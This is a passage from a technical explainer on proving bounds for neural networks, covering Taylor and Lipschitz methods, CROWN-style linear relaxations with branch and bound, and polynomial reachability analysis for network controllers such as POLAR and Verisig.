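Sharifi and Fazlyab keep the sum over layers but replace the product of norms with a better estimate. They split each activation function into a linear part and a leftover part. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting a line with slope ½ leaves a slope between −½ and ½. The linear parts of successive layers combine into one matrix, so we can multiply first and then take the norm.

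In the two-matrix example, the straight part contributes ½ × 3 = 1.5. For the leftover part we still have to use the product of norms, but with half the slope, which adds ½ × 9 = 4.5. The total is 6, compared with 9 for the simple product and a true maximum of 3. Sharifi and Fazlyab prove that their estimate is never worse than the simple product.

They also restrict the constants to the input region. For instance, if a tanh unit's pre-activation stays above 1 throughout the region, its slope there is at most 0.42 instead of 1. Entesari and colleagues instead require the constants to hold only between the expansion point c and other inputs, because a Taylor bound around c doesn't compare any other pairs. For tanh with c = 2, this reduces the Lipschitz constant from 1 to less than 0.582. In their tests on digit classifiers of various depths, constants tied to one point were much smaller than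 global ones.

### Matching the gradient

An upper bound built from a Taylor expansion matches the network's value and slope at c, while CROWN's linear bounds generally match neither. Sharifi and Fazlyab illustrate the difference with a single tanh unit, where the CROWN line approaches the tangent only as the region shrinks to a point. On the interval from −1 to 1, the line has a slope of about 0.82, while tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, where the line passes 0.05 above the curve.

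But matching the gradient doesn't guarantee a tighter bound on the maximum. On that interval, tanh reaches 0.76 and the CROWN line reaches 0.87, but the tangent line plus its quadratic remainder reaches 1.38. The Taylor approach may have an advantage in networks with several layers, because CROWN bounds each activation separately and carries the errors forward, whereas Sharifi and Fazlyab expand the network as a whole and bound a single remainder.

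Computation time matters as well as tightness. Sharifi and Fazlyab compared the methods on one time step of a simple control problem with two inputs. CROWN was accurate enough without subdividing the region. The first-order Taylor bound required splitting the region into an average of 3.5 pieces, but it took 0.04 seconds in total, compared with 3.3 seconds for CROWN.

### The quadrotor experiment

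When a region is too large for any of the bounds to settle a claim, a program can split it into parts and bound each part, a procedure called branch and bound. Sharifi and Fazlyab's version keeps a list of boxes and repeatedly picks the one with the highest upper bound, cuts it in two, and computes new bounds for the halves. The network's maximum lies between the highest lower bound found so far and the highest upper bound on the list. The program stops when the gap between these two bounds is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

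Higher-order bounds suit this procedure because the boxes keep shrinking. Entesari and Fazlyab compute L, M and T once, before any splitting, and then need only the value, gradient and Hessian at the centre of each new box. The formulas for boxes resemble those for balls, but with r in the remainders replaced by the distance from the centre to a corner, which grows with the number of inputs.

Their test case is a simulated quadrotor drone whose state is three position coordinates and three velocities. A tanh network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and three outputs steers it toward a target past two spherical obstacles. The researchers trained the network to imitate a controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. They then computed boxes guaranteed to contain every state the simulated drone could reach over ten steps, or one second of flight.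 To find each face of a box, they maximised a function of the network's output by branch and bound.

They compared their method, HiTaB, with the first-order method of Sharifi and Fazlyab. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Tolerance | Branches, first order | Branches, HiTaB | Time, first order | Time, HiTaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

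At the looser tolerance, the Hessian reduced the number of branches by a factor of 7.6 and the time by a factor of 2.9. The time fell less because each branch took about 2.6 times as long. At the tighter tolerance, the number of branches fell by a factor of only 3.7 and each branch took about 3.6 times as long, so the Hessian saved almost no time. The difference of 24 seconds is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 40 seconds.

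The second-order bound did not gain more at the tighter tolerance, although the boxes are smaller there, which might be expected to favour it. This is possibly because the bound maximises each term separately. In small boxes the cubic remainder is negligible, but the overestimate from separate maximisation shrinks only with the square of the box's size, as the first-order remainder does.

Tighter Lipschitz constants can help as much as another derivative. On the same type of quadrotor problem, at a tolerance of 0.01, Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order method needed 1.67 million branches with the simple product of norms, 0.93 million with their own estimate, and 0.46 million with LipSDP, a slower method that finds tighter constants by solving a large optimisation problem. Computing the LipSDP constants took 7.4 seconds instead of 0.16, but the whole run took 181 seconds instead of 375.

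The experiment shows that second-order bounds are practical for a small, smooth controller. Although the network has only 1,379 weights and constants, the program had to examine more than 100,000 boxes to cover one second of flight. Adding layers can by itself sharply increase computing time. In Sharifi and Fazlyab's tests on randomly initialised tanh networks, the first-order method took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three. Two other methods, which approximate one unit or layer at a time, took less than 0.2 seconds at every depth, though Sharifi and Fazlyab's method gave tight results even for the deeper networks.

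The Hessian also takes more computation as the number of inputs grows. It has 36 entries for six inputs but more than 600,000 for a digit image with 784 pixels, and the second-order method needs a new Hessian for every box. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest estimating the largest eigenvalue with iterative methods that never write out the whole matrix. These methods generally approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so a proof that relied on them would have to allow for the estimation error.

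## Enclosing a network between two linear functions

A linear relaxation is a pair of linear functions, one that stays on or below the network throughout a region and one that stays on or above it. Unlike a Taylor expansion, neither function has to match the network's value or slope at any point, so the method works for networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks.

The claim holds if the upper function's highest value on the region is below the limit. On a box where each input can move by up to d from the centre, that highest value is the function's value at the centre plus d times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes.

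### Two lines around one ReLU unit

Suppose that the pre-activation z of a ReLU unit stays between l and u throughout the region. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and equals z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and equals 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is undecided, and two lines enclose it:

a·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a between 0 and 1.

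The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, which lies on or below it. The lower line passes through the kink at zero. The gap between the upper line and ReLU is largest at the kink, where it equals u|l|/(u − l) for an input range from l to u. For a range from −1 to 1, the gap there is 0.5. The gap shrinks as the range narrows and disappears once the range no longer crosses zero.

The earlier example was 50·max(0, x − 0.1) for inputs within 0.2 of zero. The pre-activation lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the upper line for the unit is 0.25(x + 0.2). Multiplied by 50, this line reaches 5 at x = 0.2, which equals the true maximum and is half the Lipschitz bound.

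### Carrying the lines back to the inputs

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which combines the lines for single units into two linear functions of the network's inputs. To find the upper function, it works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
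2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line.
3. Write the pre-activations in these lines as weighted sums of the units one layer below, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

For the lower function, the two kinds of line swap places. CROWN starts with the first layer and finds each hidden unit's range by the same procedure, treating the unit as if it were the output. DeepPoly (Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, 2019) does the same for ReLU networks. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes the two methods as mathematically identical.

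An example network has one input x between −2 and 2. Its first layer computes p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x), and its output is max(0, z), where z = 1 − p − q. The output is a hat-shaped function of x. It is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, then falls back to 0 at x = 1 and stays there.

The upper lines of p and q are ½x + 1 and −½x + 1. Substituting them gives z ≥ 1 − (½x + 1) − (−½x + 1) = −1. The lower lines with slope 1 are x and −x, which give z ≤ 1. The x terms cancel in both cases. Using only the fact that p and q each lie between 0 and 2 would give a lower limit of −3 for z, because it ignores that p and q cannot both be large.

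With z between −1 and 1, the output is at most ½(z + 1) = 1 − ½p − ½q. Since p and q have negative weights, replacing them with their lower lines gives an upper bound of 1 − ½x + ½x = 1. A lower line with slope 0 gives a lower bound of 0. Both bounds are exact.

For a network with m layers of n units, the computation grows in proportion to m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. They note that an exact method can take hours on a network with 300 units. However, the faster method's bounds are often looser than in this example.

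### The hat function in one layer

The same hat can come from a network with one hidden layer of three units:

h(x) = max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

On the interval from −2 to 2, all three units are undecided.

| Unit | Range of its pre-activation | Upper line | Unit's value at x = 0 | Upper line at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x + 1) | −1 to 3 | ¾(x + 2) | 1 | 1.5 |
| max(0, x) | −2 to 2 | ½(x + 2) | 0 | 1 |
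| max(0, x − 1) | −3 to 1 | ¼(x + 2) | 0 | 0.5 |

For an upper bound on h, the first and third units take their upper lines. The middle unit has a weight of −2, so it takes a lower line a·x. The sum is

h(x) ≤ ¾(x + 2) + ¼(x + 2) − 2ax = 2 + (1 − 2a)x,

whose highest value on the interval is 2 + 2|1 − 2a|. The result depends on the slope a. CROWN by default sets a to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and ReLU. For the middle unit this gives a = 1 and an upper bound of 4. With a = ½ the bound is 2.

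For the lower bound, the default slopes are 1 for the first unit and 0 for the third. They give (x + 1) − (x + 2) = −1, and no other slopes give a tighter bound.

The default rule chooses each unit's slope separately, but the best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses that unit. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time, and a poor search only leaves the bound loose. Xu and colleagues also adjust slopes when computing the ranges of hidden units. Narrower ranges tighten the lines in later layers, so the final bounds can be tighter than those from a linear program that keeps the ranges fixed.

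No choice of slopes gives this network tighter bounds than −1 and 2. Using both extreme lower lines at once, with slopes 0 and 1, doesn't help either, even though they and the upper line form a triangle around the ReLU curve, which is the tightest relaxation of a single unit.

The remaining slack arises because the relaxation bounds each unit separately. At x = 0 the units' true values are 1, 0 and 0, so h = 1. The relaxation allows the first unit to be as high as 1.5 and the third as high as 0.5 while the second stays at 0, which gives h = 2. The value of 1.5 is the average of the first unit's outputs at x = −2 and x = 2. Averaging the other two units over the same inputs gives 1 and 0.5, so h would be 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 0. A relaxation that handled the three units jointly would allow only averages that use the same inputs for every unit. Since h is a weighted sum of the units, the resulting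 bounds would be exactly 0 and 1.

### Relaxation slopes and gradients

Backpropagation also carries slopes backwards through the layers, but it uses each unit's slope at a single input. CROWN uses lines that bound the unit's output over its whole input range, and it keeps track of their constant terms. If no unit is undecided, the input region lies inside one linear region of the network, so the two calculations give the same slopes and the relaxation equals the network there.

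The tangent and the relaxation can disagree widely once some units are undecided. At x = 0.5 the hat's tangent is the line 1 − x, with a slope of −1. It correctly describes small changes around 0.5, but its calculation puts no limit on the error elsewhere. At x = −2 it predicts an output of 3, while the true output is 0. With a = ½, the relaxation's upper function is a flat line at 2. This bound holds over the whole interval, but its slope of 0 doesn't show how the output responds to x near 0.5. Reading the slopes of a relaxation as an explanation of which inputs matter would therefore be a mistake.

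### Splitting on an undecided unit

Suppose a safety claim requires h to be at most 1.5. The upper bound of 2 can't show whether this holds, but branch and bound can. The previous section split the input region into smaller boxes. For ReLU networks, programs usually split on a unit instead, treating the cases where it is off and on as separate problems.

Splitting on the middle unit of the hat cuts the interval at x = 0. On the left half, the middle and third units are off, so h equals max(0, x + 1), whose pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. There h lies between the lines 0 and ½(x + 2), and therefore between 0 and 1. On the right half, the first two units are on, so h(x) = 1 − x + max(0, x − 1). The last unit lies between x − 1 and ½x, so h lies between 0 and 1 − ½x, which is at most 1. This one split makes the lower and upper bounds on h exact, although one unit in each half is still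 undecided.

| Method | Proved bounds on h |
|---|---|
| Separate interval for each unit | −4 to 4 |
| CROWN, default slopes | −1 to 4 |
| CROWN, best slopes | −1 to 2 |
| One split at x = 0, best slopes | 0 to 1 |

The choice of slopes still matters after the split. On the left half, the default rule picks a slope of 1 for the remaining unit, and the lower bound stays at −1. The choice of which unit to split matters too. Splitting on the third unit, at x = 1, leaves bounds of −0.67 and 1.33 even with the best slopes, which is enough for a limit of 1.5 but not for one of 1.2.

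Splitting k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases, so programs use quick estimates to pick the units whose splits should help most. In deeper layers, the condition that a unit is on no longer corresponds to a simple cut of the input region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds this condition to the backward pass using an adjustable number β for each split. If U is an upper bound and the unit's pre-activation z is at least 0, then U + βz is also an upper bound for any β of at least 0. The program adjusts β to minimize the highest value of this function. This method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound that solved a linear program for each case.

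Some combinations of splits are impossible. In the hat, for example, x + 1 cannot be negative while x is positive. Xu and colleagues showed that CROWN's backward pass does not reliably detect such contradictions, so branch and bound based on it alone can fail to prove a true claim even after splitting every unit, though any proof it finds is valid. Their program uses linear programming to rule out impossible cases where necessary.

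### How tight a relaxation can be

Before splitting became fast enough for larger networks, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better lines would be sufficient. It computed the best bounds that any relaxation of separate units can give by solving a linear program for every hidden unit of each network. This took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

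The table shows results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units that classify handwritten digits. Each figure is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, or might misclassify, after a small change to the pixels. The exact solver had an hour per image, and its result is a range where it ran out of time.

| Training | Largest pixel change | Exact solver | Best single-unit relaxation | Fast single-unit relaxation |
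|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make the relaxation tight | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the best relaxation could not rule out a successful attack on 61.6% of the images, although at most 34.4% were vulnerable. Over ten digit images per network, the smallest harmful change an attack found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change the relaxations could prove harmless. The ratio was below 1.5 only for networks trained to be easy to bound. Part of the slack accumulates from layer to layer, because a loose range for an early unit loosens the lines in every later layer.

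Baader and colleagues asked whether a network could avoid this slack by computing the same function differently, as the two-layer version of the hat does. For every convex or increasing piecewise linear function of one input, some network gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation. If the relaxation treats all units in a layer jointly, this holds for every piecewise linear function of one input.

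With two inputs, relaxing each unit separately gives loose bounds even for the larger of two numbers, which can be written with one ReLU unit as max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper line for the unit is ½(x − y + 1). Adding y gives an upper bound on the output of ½(x + y + 1), which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any size computes this function and has exact triangle-relaxation bounds on every box. In a small enough box around a suitable point where x = y, every unit either keeps its state or switches exactly where x = y. The network can then be reduced to the one-unit version without loosening its bounds, but the upper bound for that version is still above the true maximum.

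*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) tightens the relaxation of a single unit beyond the triangle, without considering several units together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows how much it helps to relate a unit's output to more than its own pre-activation. The upper line for the unit max(0, x − y) depends only on the difference x − y. Since x is at most 1, the unit's output also can't exceed 1 − y. Because max(x, y) = y + max(0, x − y), adding this inequality lowers the bound on max(x, y) from 1.5 to exactly 1.

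Mao and colleagues also proved that joint treatment has limits. In one of their examples, either of two hidden units can reach 2 while the other is at 0, but when both are positive their sum is at most 1, so they can never both equal 1. But the point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a relaxation built from linear inequalities cannot exclude a point between two that it must include. The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for all values the units can actually take but equals 0 at (1, 1). Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

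Relaxations that span several layers face the same problem unless they span the whole network. If a relaxation spans only a fixed fraction of the layers, Mao and colleagues can separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough layers that only pass values along. They checked these proofs in Lean, a program for verifying mathematics, and extended the result to sigmoid and tanh. The result shows that every such relaxation has bad cases, but not that a particular network is one of them. Splitting removes the slack in ReLU networks. Treating whole layers jointly never increases the worst-case number of parts needed for exact bounds, and in one example it reduces the number exponentially, though each part takes more computation.

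### Smooth and mixed nonlinearities

Any activation function can replace ReLU if two lines enclose it. For positive pre-activations, tanh bends downwards, so the line joining the ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above. For negative pre-activations, the joining line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below. If the range crosses zero, CROWN's upper line usually starts at the left end of the curve and touches it to the right of zero, while its lower line usually starts at the right end and touches the curve to the left of zero. DeepPoly uses different lines for sigmoid and tanh, so its bounds for these functions differ from CROWN's.

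Many language and image models multiply internal values together, and multiplication also has linear bounds. If v is at least l₁ and w is at least l₂, then (v − l₁)(w − l₂) cannot be negative, so vw ≥ l₂v + l₁w − l₁l₂.

Splitting is harder for these functions because a sine curve is still curved after a split, whereas a ReLU unit becomes exactly linear after one split at zero. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to such functions in a program called GenBaB. Before verification starts, GenBaB builds a table of split points, which took between 49 seconds and 13 minutes per model. For each kind of nonlinearity and each possible range, the table lists the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. To choose which unit to split, GenBaB estimates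 how much each split would improve the final bound, using linear functions saved from the first backward pass.

Shi and colleagues compared GenBaB with the same bounding method without splitting. The image claims below allow each pixel to change by 1/255. Plain CROWN could not prove these claims, and no attack refuted them.

| Network | Claims tested | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB |
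|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 units | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), 4 layers of 100 units | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 units | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Small vision transformer, 1 layer | 67 | 1 | 49 |

On the sine network, choosing which unit to split mattered far more than choosing where to split it. Choosing units by a simple extension of an older ReLU rule, and splitting each range in the middle, proved 9 claims. Better unit choices raised this to 56, and better split points then raised it to 60. Splitting helped little where the first bounds were very loose. On a nine-layer sigmoid network for handwritten digits, GenBaB proved 62 of 100 claims, the same number as without splitting.

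GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN, which also uses adjustable slopes, split conditions and extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition. GenBaB can also cover calculations outside the network. In one test, a network took electricity demands and returned an operating plan for power plants. The claims concerned physical constraints on the plan, which involve sines, squares and products. An attack refuted one of the 23 claims, and GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting.

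## Polynomial bounds for controllers that act over many steps

The bounds so far cover a single evaluation of a network. A network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each command changes the state the network receives at the next step. A safety claim about such a system concerns the whole motion, for example that a drone starting anywhere in a small box stays clear of an obstacle for the next ten seconds. Even with a proved error bound of 0.01 on one command, the proof must also account for how that error affects every later state.

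The system consists of a vehicle, called the plant, and a neural network, called the controller. The differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) describes the plant, where x is the state and u is the command. The controller computes a new command from the state at fixed intervals and holds it constant in between. The reachable set at a given time consists of every state the system can be in if it started in the initial region. No algorithm can compute this set exactly for all such systems, so verification programs compute a larger set that contains it, over a limited number of steps. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for that time.

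### Why boxes swell

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each state variable. For example, if a vehicle's position x changes by u at each step and its controller chooses u = −0.5x, each step halves the vehicle's distance to zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

A range analysis first computes the possible commands, which lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and then adds this interval to the interval of possible positions. This gives a new position between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper bound comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, which cannot occur because x = 1 always produces u = −0.5. After ten steps, the computed interval extends to 57.7 in each direction, although the true position is within 0.001 of zero.

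Boxes also lose the relationships between state variables. Suppose each step rotates the set of states by 45 degrees. If the set starts as a square, the upright box needed to hold it after one step is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates the whole box, including its empty corners, so the width grows by the same factor again. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide, a growth known as the wrapping effect.

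Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*. They simulated a machine with a rotating mass and four state variables, controlled by a ReLU network with 300 units in three hidden layers. They started from a box only 0.01 wide in each variable and alternated between analyzing the network's range and analyzing the differential equation separately. After two control steps, the enclosure of the reachable states was too large for the analysis to continue. A method that kept the link between state and command covered 20 steps.

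### Taylor model arithmetic

To keep that link, a program can store each quantity as a function of the initial state. A Taylor model of a function f on a box D is a polynomial p together with an interval I such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

The interval is a sound bound on the remainder, so it serves as e in the transfer rule. Despite the name "Taylor model", p can be any polynomial with a proven remainder interval, not only a Taylor polynomial. For example, two parallel lines that enclose a ReLU unit form a Taylor model of order 1.

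Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, give the rules for combining two models (p₁, I₁) and (p₂, I₂). The sum is

(p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂).

For the product, let r contain the terms of p₁p₂ above the chosen order, and let B(p) be an interval that contains the values of p on D. The product is

(p₁p₂ − r, I₁B(p₂) + B(p₁)I₂ + I₁I₂ + B(r)).

For example, let x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and multiply 1 + x by 1 − x, each with an interval of ±0.1. The polynomials multiply to 1 − x². Each polynomial lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so multiplying it by the other's interval adds at most ±0.15, and the product of the two intervals adds ±0.01. At order 2, the result is 1 − x² with an interval of ±0.31. At order 1, the term −x², which lies between −0.25 and 0, moves into the interval, and the result is 1 with an interval from −0.56 to 0.31. A higher order keeps more of the function in the polynomial, where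 later steps can still use it.

For the vehicle above, call the starting position s. The command is −0.5s and the new position is s − 0.5s = 0.5s, which is exact. Now suppose the network matches u = −0.5x only to within 0.01. After one step the position is 0.5s ± 0.01. After two steps the program computes 0.25s ± 0.025, although the true error can't exceed 0.015. The polynomials cancelled correctly, but the program treated the error in the position and its effect on the next command as unrelated. After ten steps the computed error bound is ±1.13.

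A symbolic remainder fixes this by treating each error as an unknown number and recording the factor that multiplies it. The first error has a factor of 1 in the position and −0.5 in the next command, so its factor in the following position is 0.5. Tracking these factors keeps the interval narrower than ±0.02, however many steps follow.

### Fitting one polynomial to the whole network

At each control step, Dutta and colleagues replace the network with a Taylor model that holds on the current reachable set. They build it in four stages:

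1. Run the network on sample states from the set and fit a polynomial to the commands by least squares.
2. Approximate the polynomial by linear pieces on small boxes, with a proved tolerance.
3. Find the largest and smallest differences between the network and the linear pieces by mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method that can represent the on and off states of ReLU units.
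4. Add the tolerance to these differences to get the interval.

The second stage avoids comparing the network with the polynomial directly. A direct comparison would combine on-off choices with curved functions, which optimisation programs can't handle even for tiny networks. The polynomial comes from samples and carries no guarantee, but the result is sound because the last three stages cover every state in the set.

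For the rotating mass, starting from a box 0.1 wide in each variable, the fit gave

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄,

plus ten quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The proved error was at most 0.018. The command varies by about 0.43 across this box. A range analysis would treat all of that variation as uncertainty, while the polynomial leaves an uncertain band only 0.036 wide.

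Dutta and colleagues tested ten systems with two to four state variables, controlled by networks of 56 to 500 units. Computing reachable sets over 20 to 100 control steps took between 6.5 seconds and 18 minutes. The combination of range analysis and a differential-equation solver failed on all ten. They also computed reachable sets for ten seconds of flight by a drone model with 17 state variables, starting from a box at most 0.01 wide. They report that the method is weak on large initial sets, where a low-degree polynomial fits poorly, and on systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge.

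ReachNN, a 2019 program by several of POLAR's developers, also approximates the network as a whole but bounds the error differently. It measures the gap between the network and the polynomial on a grid of inputs and adds an allowance for the inputs in between. For a single input that ranges over an interval of width w, with m evenly spaced test points and a Lipschitz constant L, the allowance is Lw/m. Every input is within w/(2m) of a test point, and over that distance the network and the polynomial can each change by at most Lw/(2m). For L = 10, w = 0.2 and m = 100, the allowance is 0.02. Samples can support a proof here because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the gap can change between them. But a grid with 100 points per input needs 10,000 points for two inputs and 100 million for four, and Huang and colleagues observe that whole-network methods don't scale beyond a few inputs.

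### Propagating Taylor models layer by layer

The alternative is to carry Taylor models through the network in the same direction as an ordinary evaluation. Verisig 2.0, which Ivanov and colleagues published in 2021, does this for sigmoid and tanh networks. It expands each activation function as a Taylor polynomial, so it can't handle ReLU. POLAR removes this restriction. For each layer, it

1. multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the constants,
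2. finds the range of each unit's pre-activation,
3. encloses the activation function on that range in a polynomial with an interval, and
4. substitutes the incoming model into this polynomial.

For the third step POLAR can use a Bernstein polynomial, which needs only values of the activation function and no derivatives. On a range from a to b, write t = (z − a)/(b − a), so that t runs from 0 to 1. The Bernstein polynomial of order k is

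B(z) = Σ σ(a + s(b − a)/k) · C(k, s) · tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ, with s running from 0 to k,

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from k. It is a weighted average of the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points.

For ReLU on the range from −1 to 1, order 1 gives ½(z + 1), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. Order 2 gives ¼(z + 1)². Both lie on or above ReLU, and so does every higher order, because ReLU is convex and a weighted average of a convex function's values is never below its value at the average point. The gap is largest at the kink. To the left of it, ReLU is flat while B rises. To the right, ReLU has slope 1 and B never rises faster than that. So the largest gap is simply B(0), and

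B(z) − ½B(0) with the interval ±½B(0)

is a proved Taylor model of ReLU.

Raising the order tightens this enclosure slowly. B(0) is 0.5 at order 1, 0.25 at order 2 and still 0.14 at order 8. At high orders, halving the gap takes about four times the order because the polynomial is being fitted to a kink.

*BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses the same polynomials to bound ReLU networks, with B(z) as the upper curve and B(z) − B(0) as the lower one. On the range from −6 to 10, these curves enclose an area of 37.5 at order 2, 28.1 at order 3 and 16.9 at order 8. The paper's table lists an area of 80 for the older relaxations, but that is the whole area under the upper line. The area between two parallel lines is 60, and the triangle from the previous section has an area of only 30. So for a single unit, the Bernstein enclosure is smaller than the triangle from order 3 upwards,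 though only slightly at order 3.

These programs also use Bernstein polynomials to bound a polynomial's range. If we write a polynomial as a weighted sum of the terms C(k, s)tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ, its values for t between 0 and 1 lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For example, 4t − 4t² has the coefficients 0, 2 and 0, so it lies between 0 and 2. Its true range is 0 to 1, while interval arithmetic on the two terms gives −4 to 4.

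Where the activation function is smooth, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein enclosure and keeps the one that leaves the smaller interval after the fourth step. Comparing the intervals before substitution would be unreliable, because a polynomial that fits the activation function more closely can also be steeper, which magnifies the error already in its input. POLAR also uses symbolic remainders between layers. It multiplies the matrices that act on an early error before it computes the interval, much as Sharifi and Fazlyab combine the linear parts of successive layers before taking a norm.

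### Sizes and times

Huang and colleagues compared POLAR with the earlier programs, and the table shows part of their results. They ran POLAR and Verisig 2.0 on one processor core, and ran ReachNN\*, a later version of ReachNN, with a graphics card.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | POLAR | ReachNN\* | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 5 | 3 | 3 × 100, ReLU | 5 s | 117 s | not applicable |
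| Benchmark 5 | 3 | 3 × 100, sigmoid | 25 s | 41 s | 280 s |
| Benchmark 6 | 4 | 3 × 20, tanh | 32 s | 2,416 s | 100 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20, tanh | 312 s | not proved | 5,045 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 194 s | not applicable | not proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 1,271 s | not applicable | not proved |

Sherlock, the program that Dutta and colleagues extended, took 15 seconds on the ReLU network in the first row. The comparison comes from POLAR's developers, who may have tuned their program better than the others. But the difference on the quadrotor is probably too large for tuning to explain. POLAR covered 50 control steps in 21 minutes, whereas Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for three steps, and at the fourth its intervals for the network's commands reached 10¹⁵.

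Symbolic remainders account for much of this. For a small initial set and polynomials of order 3, they cut the width of the final interval for one state variable by a factor of eight. Bernstein polynomials made little difference in that case. With the largest initial set, however, POLAR completed the 50 steps only when it could use both techniques, although it used Bernstein polynomials for 3% of the units.

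The size of the initial set limits the method more than the size of the network does. These are the quadrotor results at order 4 with both techniques:

| Radius of the initial set | Width of the final interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00006 | 270 s |
| 0.1 | 0.00019 | 304 s |
| 0.2 | 0.00081 | 396 s |
| 0.4 | 0.037 | 1,271 s |

The last doubling of the radius widened the interval by a factor of 46. The computation for the largest set failed at orders 2 and 3. A claim about 50 steps is therefore much easier to prove when the starting state is known precisely.

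### A spacecraft controller with an estimated remainder

*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) applies polynomials to an entire flight at once. The first case is a spacecraft that has to meet a target in orbit. Its controller imitates time-optimal steering and has four inputs, five hidden layers of 32 sine units each, and two outputs. Sine has derivatives of every order, so Taylor's theorem applies.

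The researchers insert the network into the equations of motion and run a numerical integrator on polynomials of order 4 in the initial position instead of on numbers. The result is a polynomial that maps the initial position to the position and velocity at closest approach. Because the time of closest approach differs between trajectories, they also expand that time and solve for it.

The flight is acceptable if

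½[(d/5)² + (v/0.01)²] ≤ 1,

where d is the remaining distance in metres and v the remaining speed in metres per second. A spacecraft that misses by 5 metres at 0.01 metres per second just passes. So does one that misses by 7 metres at zero speed.

One polynomial isn't accurate over the whole initial region, which extends 55 metres to either side of the planned start in one direction and 150 metres in the other. The program therefore splits the region wherever the estimated error exceeds a tolerance, along the variable that contributes most to that error. This produced 35 pieces. To bound the polynomial on a piece, Evans and Armellin scale each variable to lie between −1 and 1. Each term is then at most as large as its coefficient in absolute value, so the sum of the coefficients' absolute values bounds the polynomial. They then add an allowance for the remainder.

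Of the 35 pieces, 30 passed, making up 92.2% of the initial region. On the other five, the bound exceeded 1, with a maximum of 2.33. A failed piece is not necessarily dangerous, since adding up absolute values can overestimate the polynomial.

Whether a passed piece is safe depends on the allowance for the remainder, and here the method departs from Taylor model arithmetic. For each order i up to 4, the program adds up the sizes of the coefficients to get a total Sᵢ. It fits an exponential curve A·e^(Bi) to these totals, reads off the value at order 5, and uses it as the error bound. Suppose that the totals for orders 1 to 4 are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The curve predicts 0.00001 for order 5. But the function

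0.1x + 0.01x² + 0.001x³ + 0.0001x⁴ + 5x⁵

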